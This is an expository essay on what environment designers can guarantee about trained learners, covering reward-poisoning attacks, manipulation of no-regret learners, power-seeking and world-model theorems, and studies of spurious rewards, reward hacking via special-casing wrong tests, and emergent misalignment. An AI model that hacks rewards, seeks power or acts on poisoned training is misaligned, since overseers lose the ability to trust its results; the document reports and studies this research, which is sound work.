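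Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a test in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*. They solve an optimization problem to find rewards of the required linear form that leave the target's rewards unchanged and put it ahead by a margin ε*. If ε* is positive, an attacker can make any no-regret learner follow the target in all but a vanishing share of episodes, with a vanishing average attack cost. Otherwise, the target is "intrinsically robust", and the cost of a successful attack grows in proportion to the length of training, even against a standard learner with no special defenses.

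They tried the test on three simulated control tasks, with targets such as making a running robot run backward. A neural network first learned features in which each task was approximately linear. The attack produced the target behavior in 97% to 100% of cases where the test predicted success, and failed in 88% to 93% of cases where the test predicted failure. But the features varied between training runs, so the same task could count as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. To choose the policy, a designer may therefore need to know what features the buyer's learner uses, as well as the environment and a regret bound.

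### Opponents with aims of their own

Some environments contain another party who adapts to the learner, such as a seller who sets prices for an automated bidder. This party can influence the learner's rewards only through its own moves. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) examines how much such a party can gain in a repeated two-player game.

Their benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*. This is the most the other player, the leader, can earn per round by announcing a strategy in advance and letting the learner choose its best response. The strategy may be random, such as tossing a coin to choose between two moves. The leader never earns more than this in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

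Deng and colleagues prove that the leader can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant. The leader repeats the Stackelberg strategy with a small change that makes the desired response strictly best for the learner. If that response is better than any other by at least 0.01 and the learner's regret is R(T) = √T, the learner departs from it at most 100,000 times in a million rounds, or 10%. A larger change reduces the departures but moves the leader further from its ideal strategy.

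Against some no-regret learners, the leader can do much better. The following game is a version of their example, with the leader's payoff listed first in each cell and the learner's second.

| Leader's move | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the leader commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the leader loses 2. If the leader plays Bottom at most half the time, no response from the learner gives the leader more than 0 on average, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

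Now suppose the learner always plays whichever action would have earned the most so far. Exp3 and many other no-regret algorithms behave roughly like this, and Deng and colleagues call them *mean-based*. The leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

| After round | Left's total | Middle's total | Right's total | Learner's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
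| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (end) |

The learner plays Left for 550 rounds and Right for the other 450, and the leader earns 2 in each round of Right. The leader therefore collects 900 in total, or 0.9 per round, in a game with a Stackelberg value of 0. Yet the learner has no regret, because it earned 0 overall and no single action played throughout would have earned more. Middle was the best response for the last 500 rounds, but the learner never switched to it because its running totals still included the earlier rounds in which the leader played Top.

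*Swap regret* detects this mistake. It is the most a learner could have gained by picking a substitute for each action and playing that substitute every time instead. Here the learner would have gained 1 in each of 450 rounds by playing Middle whenever it played Right, so its swap regret is 450. A learner whose swap regret is close to zero at both round 500 and round 1,000 has to play Middle in about 450 of the last 500 rounds. So two learners without ordinary regret can face the same sequence of moves and finish with different policies.

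Deng and colleagues prove that the leader can earn at most about the Stackelberg value against a learner with low swap regret. Low swap regret means that each action the learner plays is nearly a best response to the leader's average behavior in the rounds where the learner plays it. The leader could have announced that average as a fixed strategy, so the leader earns at most about the Stackelberg value in those rounds. Ordinary low regret is enough if the learner has only two actions, or if the two players' payoffs always sum to the same constant.

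Low swap regret is also necessary to hold the leader to the Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that if an algorithm has a swap regret of S on some sequence of rewards, one can construct a game in which the leader earns S/2 more than that value.

1. Give the leader one move for each round of the bad sequence. If the leader makes move i and the learner plays j, the learner receives what j earned in round i of the sequence.
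2. Let f be the replacement rule that would have gained S. Set the leader's payoff to half of what the learner would gain by playing f(j) instead of j.
3. The leader makes its moves in order. The learner sees the bad sequence, responds as it did before, and hands the leader S/2.
4. If the leader commits to a fixed strategy instead, the learner plays a best response. Replacing a best response gains nothing, so the leader earns at most 0.

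Hartline describes a method by Blum and Mansour that achieves low swap regret by running a separate copy of a low-regret algorithm for each action. But the protection this gives can be slow to take effect. In his example, the learner earns a small amount η if it plays Right when the leader plays Up, and 0 otherwise. The leader earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. If the leader plays Up with any positive probability, the learner's best response is Right, so the leader's Stackelberg value is 0.

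If the learner tolerates a swap regret of r per round, it may keep playing Left while the leader plays Up in a fraction r/η of the rounds. The leader then earns r/η per round on average, which is 0.5 when η = 0.001 and r = 0.0005. For two actions, the Blum–Mansour method can bring r down to about 2.35/√T, so with the same η it takes about 55 billion rounds to guarantee that the leader gains no more than 0.01 per round. This is the departures bound again, with a very small Δ.

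Ordinary swap regret is also too weak for more complicated games, such as *Bayesian games*, in which the learner sees private information, called its context, before it acts. Mansour and colleagues show that a leader can still earn much more than the Stackelberg value when the learner runs a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each context. Part of the difficulty is defining a swap. Suppose a learner chooses between actions 0 and 1 with equal probability in each of two contexts. It could be mixing the plans "always 0" and "always 1", or mixing two plans that each switch actions between contexts. A rule that replaces whole plans may treat these cases differently, although the learner's behavior within each context is the same.

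In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) solve this problem with a new measure, *profile swap regret*. It covers Bayesian games and extensive-form games, in which players take several actions in sequence, as in poker. They prove that keeping profile swap regret low is necessary and sufficient to prevent this kind of manipulation, and they give efficient algorithms that keep it low. But calculating it from a record of play is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists in general. A buyer would have to rely on a proof about the algorithm, because a log of its behavior may not be enough to determine whether it belongs in C.

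### Rare situations

A regret bound gives little protection in situations that seldom arise. Suppose a learner in e has a chance to delete a user's file once in every 10,000 steps, and each deletion loses 1. Over a million steps, a learner that deletes the file at all 100 chances loses 100, well within a limit of √T = 1,000. The limit rules out deleting every time only after 100 million steps, and it takes a trillion steps to guarantee that the learner deletes files on at most 1% of its chances.

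Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the usual regret bounds grow in proportion to the range of possible rewards. Multiplying the penalty by 100 makes each deletion subtract 100 times as much reward, but it also allows 100 times as much regret. Rare states cause the same problem in the recipe for rewards, which divides χ by the fraction of time a neighbor spends in the state. If a neighbor spends one step in 10,000 there and scores as well as the target, a margin of 0.1 requires a penalty of 1,000.

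The designer can make the situation common. If the chance to delete a file arises every ten steps, a million steps contain 100,000 chances, and the learner can delete files on at most 1% of them. But the designer has to know in advance which situations matter.

### Traps and the choice of comparison

A learner that has fallen into a trap can still be asymptotically optimal, but it can't have low regret if regret compares it with the best policy from the first step. This stricter requirement can be impossible to meet. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two environments. In one, a certain first move leads to the best possible outcome forever and any other move leads to the worst. In the other, the outcomes are reversed. Whatever probability a learner gives to that move, it loses at least half of the attainable reward in one of the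 two environments. No learner has low regret in both, so C is empty and any guarantee about its members is vacuous.

Theorists avoid this by considering only environments where mistakes are recoverable, such as bandits. A learner with low regret in those environments may still behave badly in others. In another of the post's examples, one action is always better than the other, and the learner also sees a stream of 0s and 1s. It plays the worse action as long as the stream alternates perfectly, and switches permanently to the better one when the pattern first breaks. In a bandit where each symbol is equally likely at every step, the pattern breaks after a couple of steps on average, so the learner loses very little. If the stream always alternates, the learner plays the worse action forever. The post concedes that the example is contrived and that training may seldom produce such a learner,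 but a regret bound for bandits does not rule it out.

A bound that holds for every sequence of rewards, like the one for Exp3, does exclude it. But such bounds use a weaker comparison, between what the learner earned and what a fixed action would have earned if everything else had happened as it did. As Hartline explains, the standard model assumes that an action affects only the current round's payoff.

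The difference matters when the environment reacts to the learner's actions. Suppose an opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. The learner's reward each round is 0.6 if both cooperate, 1 if only the learner defects, 0.2 if both defect, and 0 if only the learner cooperates. Always cooperating gives an average reward of 0.6 per round, while always defecting gives barely more than 0.2 over many rounds.

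Defecting always looks at least 0.2 better than cooperating when the opponent's moves are held fixed. A learner whose regret on this measure is at most √T therefore cooperates at most 5,000 times in a million rounds. When regret is measured against the best policy in the actual environment, each defection loses at least 0.2 once the opponent has retaliated, so a learner with the same bound defects only about 5,000 times. A designer who built this opponent to teach cooperation would get about 99.5% defection from the first learner and about 99.5% cooperation from the second.

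## Guarantees about one property of the policy instead of the whole policy

Two strongly optimal learners may settle on different arms that each give a reward of 1, but both learners almost entirely stop pulling the safe arm. If a designer needs only this shared behavior, they don't have to fix the rest of the policy.

Fixing a policy means choosing a property P that only one policy has. More policies satisfy a weaker P, so the guarantee can hold for a larger class C of learners. The forum post *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* takes this approach, looking for the features of an environment that make goal-driven behavior necessary instead of starting from an idealized agent.

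### Keeping options open

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli study whether agents keep their options open. They call this power-seeking because an agent that can still reach many outcomes has more control over the future. An earlier theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) covered only optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a much weaker condition.

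Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it can end up in a red, green or blue room. The trainer assigns the values 10, 5, 2 and 0 to the four outcomes in some order. This assignment is the *parameter* θ, and the 24 possible assignments form its *orbit*.

Let A contain only shutdown and B the three rooms, and let p(X | θ) be the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in X. A decision rule is *retargetable* from A to B if some fixed rearrangement of the values in θ makes B more likely than A whenever p(A | θ) > p(B | θ). The rule is n-retargetable if there are n such rearrangements and they never produce the same parameter twice.

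An agent that picks the most valuable outcome is 3-retargetable:

1. In 6 of the 24 assignments, shutdown has the value 10, so the agent goes left.
2. Take one of these 6 and swap the values of shutdown and the red room. The red room now has the value 10, so the agent goes right. Swapping shutdown with the green or blue room has the same effect.
3. These swaps never produce the same assignment twice, because the room with the value 10 identifies the swap, and undoing it recovers the original.
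4. The 6 assignments that send the agent left therefore lead to 18 different ones that send it right.

In general, if a rule is n-retargetable, B is at least as likely as A for at least n/(n + 1) of the parameter settings in every orbit, which is what "most parameter settings" means in the theorem. Here the share is 3/4.

This argument does not require the agent to choose well. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same tendency holds for any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. The table applies several rules to all 24 assignments.

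| Rule | Right more likely | Equal | Left more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best outcome | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Pick the second best | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Pick the worst | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Pick each outcome with probability proportional to e^value | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Draw two outcomes at random and keep the better | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick any outcome at random | 24 | 0 | 0 |
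| Always go left | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Some learning algorithms qualify too. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples is a bandit algorithm that tries five actions, estimates their rewards and then sticks with the one that looks best. It is 4-retargetable away from any single action.

The rule "always go left" is a constant learner, and the theorem excludes it because no change of values alters its choice. But "always go right" qualifies trivially, since it never prefers A and so has no such preference to reverse. Retargetability therefore does not require a learner to use its experience. Among constant learners, it excludes only those that lack the property in question.

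### Why the trainer can escape

The theorem counts parameter settings, and a trainer does not have to pick a typical one. If the trainer gives shutdown the value 10, the agent that picks the best outcome goes left every time, and the 18 other assignments don't matter. Turner and Tadepalli give a similar example from Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple. If the only reward is for being in the starting state, any reasonable algorithm learns to stay there. The share of 3/4 is a probability only if the trainer is equally likely to choose each of the 24 orders.

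Rewards are part of the environment, so changing θ changes e. The theorem therefore covers most environments in a family, whereas the designer's promise concerns one particular environment. In the robot example, no assignment makes the robot go right under every qualifying rule. If shutdown is the best outcome, the robot goes left under "pick the best". If shutdown is second best, it goes left under "pick the second best", and so on down to the worst. Under each of these rules the robot goes left in only 6 of the 24 cases, but the 6 cases differ from rule to rule. To promise something about one environment, the designer has to know more about the learner than that it is retargetable.

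The result also depends on whether the trainer rearranges the values of actions or the values of later outcomes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless it climbs down a ladder, which is one of five possible actions. If the parameter assigns values to actions, most settings favor one of the other four, and the player dies. But most settings favor climbing down if the parameter assigns values to later outcomes, because survival makes more outcomes possible.

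A buyer may also find it hard to check whether a neural network's training is retargetable. DQN, a 2015 algorithm, never learns to leave the first room of the game, so changing the rewards cannot retarget it to another room. Go-Explore, which explores far better, can probably be retargeted. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because a useful training method has to work for many different tasks.

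In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad criticizes the use of such theorems to predict catastrophe. He separates the claim that power would help agents achieve many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. For example, money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

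Thorstad mainly targets the earlier theorem about optimal policies, though he expects many of his remarks to apply to its successors. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem concerns what a rule chooses, not only what would help it, but Thorstad's objection still applies to the step from "most settings" to the settings that training will produce. A count of reachable rooms also doesn't measure how much harm an agent would accept to reach them. Turner and Tadepalli write that their results don't prove that people will build unaligned, power-seeking AI.

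*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic, but objects that the existing theorems make specific assumptions about agents' final goals, typically that they maximize discounted reward, and about the decisions they face. It defines power in several other ways and argues that each kind of power is useful for a wide range of goals. According to the paper, such results should predict behavior better when agents have a chance of gaining nearly absolute power. The objection about discounted reward applies more to the 2019 theorem than to the 2022 one, which requires neither discounting nor maximization.

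### Recovering the environment from the policy

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result about what an agent knows. If an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains an approximate *world model*, which is an estimate, for each state s and action a, of the probability p that the next state will be s′.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can see the current state. Every state must be reachable from every other. The agent's policy is deterministic and takes the history and a goal as inputs.

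A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each to be met now, at the next step or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less,

probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × highest probability any policy could achieve.

Suppose a door opens with probability 0.3 each time the agent pushes it, then closes again. Someone who doesn't know this probability can estimate it by questioning the agent.

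1. Choose a number of trials N and two actions to serve as signals, say pressing a red button and pressing a blue one.
2. For a number k, give the agent this either-or goal: press red first and then have the door open at most k times in N pushes, or press blue first and then have it open more than k times.
3. Record only the agent's first action, which shows which alternative it has chosen.
4. Raise k from 0 and find the first k at which the agent presses red. Call it k*, and estimate p as k*/N.

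With N = 10, the chances are:

| k | Door opens at most k times | More than k times | Best first action | Allowed if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue | Blue |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Blue | Either |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Red | Either |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red | Red |

An optimal agent switches at k = 3, which gives the correct estimate of 0.3. With a failure rate of 0.5, the agent may switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate is between 0.2 and 0.4. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is never more than

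√(p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ))).

Since N trials need a goal of depth n = 2N + 1, this equals √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). With 1,000 trials, an agent with δ = 0.5 gives the door's probability to within about 0.02, and even one with δ = 0.9 gives it to within about 0.05. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole model.

This guarantee requires long-range goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next state alone while its choices give no information about p. For example, if all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever those effects are.

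The accuracy is also poor for rare events. If p is 0.001, then with δ = 0.5 and 1,000 trials the allowed error is about 0.0014, which is larger than p, so the agent need not know that the event is possible.

### Which learners the theorem covers

The restriction applies to the finished policy, so the buyer can use any training method and network design. A policy that ignores its goal fails immediately, because it can't satisfy both "press red now" and "press blue now".

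A constant learner may still pass in a single environment if its author knew the environment and wrote a competent policy for it. That policy then contains the model because the author put it there. But no constant learner can pass in every environment. With k = 5 and N = 10, pressing red has a 95% chance of success for the original door. For a door that opens 80% of the time, red has a 3% chance and blue has a 97% chance. A learner that always outputs the same policy presses the same button in both environments, so it can't meet a failure rate of 0.5 in both, and any learner that can must use its experience.

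This is an advantage over the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite for the claim that any good controller of a system must be a model of it. As Richens and colleagues point out, the "model" in that theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. At depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, yet the recovery still worked. However, these agents planned with an explicit world model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can find a model known to be there. It did not test agents built without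 one.

### Objections and extensions

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that real agents won't have a uniform failure rate. They prove that if an agent is deterministic, has no memory and isn't optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which its failure rate exceeds δ. For example, if an agent succeeds at a task 90% as often as possible, and does no better on each attempt when it has to succeed 50 times in a row, its relative success falls to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This limits Richens and colleagues' conclusion that even a high failure rate implies an arbitrarily accurate model if the agent can handle deep enough goals, because few agents may keep any fixed failure rate at such depths.

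Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition's probability. For δ below 1/2, their bound on the error is

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

With p = 0.3, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.017, compared with 0.067 from the original bound. The second term does not shrink as n grows. The procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices fit it. A designer who wrote e knows this probability, but an outside tester may not. For transitions that fail the check, a wrong model can fit the agent's behavior as well as the true one.

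*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. The door example shows why a limit like this is needed. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between red and blue, then pursues its choice as well as possible, succeeds half the time whatever p is. That is at least half of the best achievable probability, so the agent meets δ = 1/2 without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent has to master.

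Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent can't see the whole state. Cifuentes covers this case. Goyal and Yadav also cover it, for optimal agents that the tester can repeatedly reset, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) looks for similar requirements on an agent's memory.

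*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, an earlier paper by Richens and Everitt, considers a range of changes to the environment instead of a range of goals. It shows that an agent with low regret under enough such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, which represents what causes what. Richens and colleagues show that handling such changes takes strictly more knowledge than handling many goals in one fixed environment.

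The main limitation for the designer is that these theorems concern what an agent knows, while the designer's promise was about what it does. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. The model also doesn't determine which goals the agent will pursue after deployment. Suppose e contains a command that deletes a file and a backup that restores it. To recover the command's effects, a tester has to give the agent goals that involve running the command repeatedly. An agent that refuses those goals has a failure rate of 1 on them, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Any agent the theorem does cover must know what the command does and be willing to run it on request.

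## Whether real training methods agree in the same environment

Most of the counterexamples to the designer's promise so far are artificial learners. No company would train its product with a constant learner or deliberately give it a dogmatic prior. If the methods that buyers use all reach similar policies in the same environment, the designer could restrict C to those methods and still make a useful promise.

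Testing whether training methods agree means keeping the environment or dataset the same and changing something about the learner, such as its update rule, starting weights or random seed (the number that determines the chance events in a training run). The trained policies may agree in situations like those in training but disagree in others, so agreement in each kind of situation needs separate evidence.

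### The view that the data decide

James Betker (2023), in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, argues that the learner hardly matters. He spent almost a year training generative models at OpenAI and noticed how similar his training runs were. Given enough weights and training time, he writes, nearly every model trained on the same dataset "converges to the same point". For example, he says that large convolutional networks produce the same images as transformers, and that models that build an image piece by piece produce the same images as models that refine it from random noise. He concludes that names such as ChatGPT and Claude really refer to datasets.

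The essay gives no measurements, but there is good reason to expect training methods to agree, at least roughly. Training penalizes a generative model for any gap between its probabilities and the frequencies in the dataset. With unlimited data, capacity and training time, only one set of probabilities minimizes the penalty, so every method that succeeds arrives at the same one. This argument applies only to inputs that appear in the dataset, because the penalty doesn't depend on what the model does with any others.

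Betker's models also learn from a fixed dataset, whereas two reinforcement learners may never get the same data to begin with.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human-written text is running out as a source of progress. They expect future agents to learn mostly from data they gather themselves over long streams of interaction, with rewards based on measurable consequences in the world. The environment would then be the main source of what a capable agent knows, but their argument doesn't require any two agents to learn the same things from the same environment.

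The post *Making alignment a law of the universe* treats a language model's training text as its environment. If the text consistently describes objects falling, a model needs to learn about gravity to predict it. If much of the text described a technology that reverses gravity, the model would learn about that too, and might use it when asked to design a rocket. The post proposes having an existing model rewrite training text according to a set of principles, then training one model on the original and another on the revision. It reports no results. It also predicts that later training will suppress what a model learned from its first dataset without erasing it. If so, two models could go through the same final environment and still keep different habits from their earlier training.

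### Equal scores, different behavior

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues ran an early test of this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained copies of a model on the same data, with the same architecture and settings, changing only the random seed. The copies scored almost equally on ordinary test data but differed noticeably on stress tests, such as recognizing corrupted photographs. The researchers found similar problems in medical imaging and language processing.

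Ordinary test data resemble the training data, so Betker would predict the equal scores. But two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of cases. Changing the seed is about the smallest change anyone can make to a learner, so buyers who use different algorithms have even less reason to expect their models to agree on unfamiliar inputs.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, gives a well-known example from CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, so the learner's inductive bias, rather than the environment, determined which one it learned. This is weaker evidence that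 learners diverge, because similar learners might all learn to go right.

### What random rewards bring out

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten language models in the same training setup. The models answered mathematics questions, and an algorithm called GRPO adjusted their weights. GRPO makes an answer more probable if its reward is above the average for a group of answers to the same question, and less probable if it is below.

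Normally a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding any answer in the requested format, rewarding only particular wrong answers, and rewarding answers at random with probability 1/2. With random rewards, every policy earns 1/2 per question on average, so no policy has any regret, and the designer cannot use a regret bound to predict what the model will learn.

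Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and some got worse.

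Shao and colleagues trace part of the difference to a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. In 65% of its answers it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no way to run the code and had to make up the output. After training with random rewards, it did this in up to 95.6% of answers. Whether the habit helps depends on the model:

| Model | Answers with code before training | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change in accuracy when made to start with Python |
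|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 35.0% | +15.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 points |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 points |

With correct rewards, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B moved away from code. Across the rewards that changed its strategy, the switch from code accounted for about 94% of its improvement. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 58% of the improvement came from problems where it switched to code.

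Shao and colleagues then added a condition that an answer could earn a reward only if it contained no Python. Under this condition, rewarding the right format no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but OLMo2-7B-SFT, which had got worse when rewarded for format alone, gained 8.9 points. Code isn't the whole explanation, because rewarding wrong answers still helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 when Python was excluded.

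### Why random rewards might help

The first version of the paper did not establish the mechanism. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to *clipping*, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change the probability of each piece of text. With the usual setting, training stops pushing a probability further once it has risen or fallen by 20%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, show why this could favor what a model already tends to do. If a piece of text has a probability of 0.85, its lower limit is 0.68, but its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore limits only the random downward pushes. At a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, so the upward and downward pushes roughly cancel.

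Shao and colleagues found that runs with clipping improved and wrote more code. They removed clipping in three different ways, and none of those runs reproduced this pattern within 650 steps. Other runs without clipping improved or got worse depending on the random seed.

Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more likely to recall answers to test problems it had already seen. When given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer 53.6% of the time. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any problem word for word.

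They then created arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. On these, correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding everything except the correct answer quickly ruined its performance. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct responded in a broadly similar way, though it improved less. This is some of the better evidence for the designer's side. When the rewards were informative and the models couldn't rely on memory, the environment determined whether two quite different models got better or worse.

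Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorization inside the network. During training with wrong rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got steadily better at predicting the memorized answers but worse at predicting the full text of problem and answer. Llama and OLMo got worse at both. Yan and colleagues also copied internal activity from the trained Qwen model into the original. Layers 18 to 20 appeared to trigger the recall, and strengthening or weakening certain units there raised or lowered the model's score on memorized problems.

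Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of the text, and the model often improved more without it. They also trained a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers. With random rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 as the updates became too large. With clipping, the score rose without collapsing. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model that may also have memorized the test, did not make similar gains.

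Chen and colleagues therefore think a model's strength matters more than its memory. But they report signs that the models behind their Llama version had seen MATH-500, so that version's improvement is weak evidence against the memory explanation.

Their explanation is based on how much useful signal random rewards destroy. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are correct. With accurate rewards, the correct answers' rewards would exceed the group average by a total of 12 × (1 − 12/16) = 3. With random rewards, the expected loss of this signal is also 3, so on average none remains. If 8 of the 16 were correct, the accurate signal and the expected loss would both be 4, but the actual loss would vary more. This helps explain why strong models fluctuate less during training, but not why their scores rise.

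Some of the gains may also come from how researchers measured the starting scores. Shao and colleagues found that even a prompt of meaningless placeholder text could substantially raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score. According to Wu and colleagues, the model's apparent gains mostly bring it to the score it already gets without the standard chat format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the score the original model gets with a few worked examples in its prompt.

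These objections make the improvement look smaller, and it is still unclear which mechanism matters most. The designer's problem remains either way, because the same questions, rewards and algorithm changed different models in different ways.

Differences in the models' earlier training data probably explain much of the difference in their behavior, so Betker could reply that data still decided the outcome. But someone who designs and sells a reinforcement learning environment doesn't control what data the buyer's model was trained on earlier, so from the designer's point of view that data is part of the learner.

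### The same answers with different instructions

Random rewards are an extreme case. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) trained only on answers that any designer would want to reward. Each programming problem came with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by handling the wrong test as a special case. They counted this as *reward hacking*, which means earning reward by a shortcut the designer did not intend.

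The researchers first told GPT-4o-mini to pass each problem's tests even if that required special treatment, and it hacked 28% of the time. They generated ten answers per problem, threw out the hacks and checked many of the remaining answers by hand. This left 146 honest solutions with their reasoning. They then trained the model on these solutions, either with the original instruction or without it.

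The model hacked less on new problems when the instruction was kept, as one would expect, but hacked more than it had before training when the instruction was removed. The new problems came from the same source as the training problems, so unfamiliar situations can't explain the difference.

The reasoning in the honest solutions can probably explain the hacking. The test cases came up in the reasoning for half of these solutions, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. With the instruction removed, the model learned to think about the tests without being asked to, and this sometimes led to a hack. Azarbal and colleagues agreed with commenters that training on the final programs alone would be a valuable check, but they had not done it.

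They also used the 146 honest solutions to train other OpenAI models, again without the instruction. GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started out hacking often, hacked less. The direction of the change thus depended on how often the model hacked before training. A commenter plausibly suggested that a model that rarely hacks learns to consider hacking, while one that already considers it learns to decide against it. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

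Alex Turner, who mentored the project, sees the result as support for his view that reward reinforces whatever computation led to it. Another commenter pointed out that training pushes a network toward the easiest way of producing the rewarded text, which might differ from how it first produced that text. The easiest way depends on the network, so this is another effect of inductive bias.

The experiment covers one type of programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. Azarbal and colleagues don't think this effect explains why leading models hack. But the experiment shows that a perfect grader is not enough to make hacking less common, even on the kind of problem it graded.

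Adding an instruction during training can also make a model generalize better. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an instruction, it learned both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model, tested without that sentence, answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to capitalize instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

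Tan and colleagues used the same method against *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior also starts to misbehave in other areas. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may express hostility toward people. The researchers trained one model on insecure code alone and another on the same code with an instruction that called the model "a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without the instruction, both models wrote insecure code, but the second misbehaved much less on unrelated questions.

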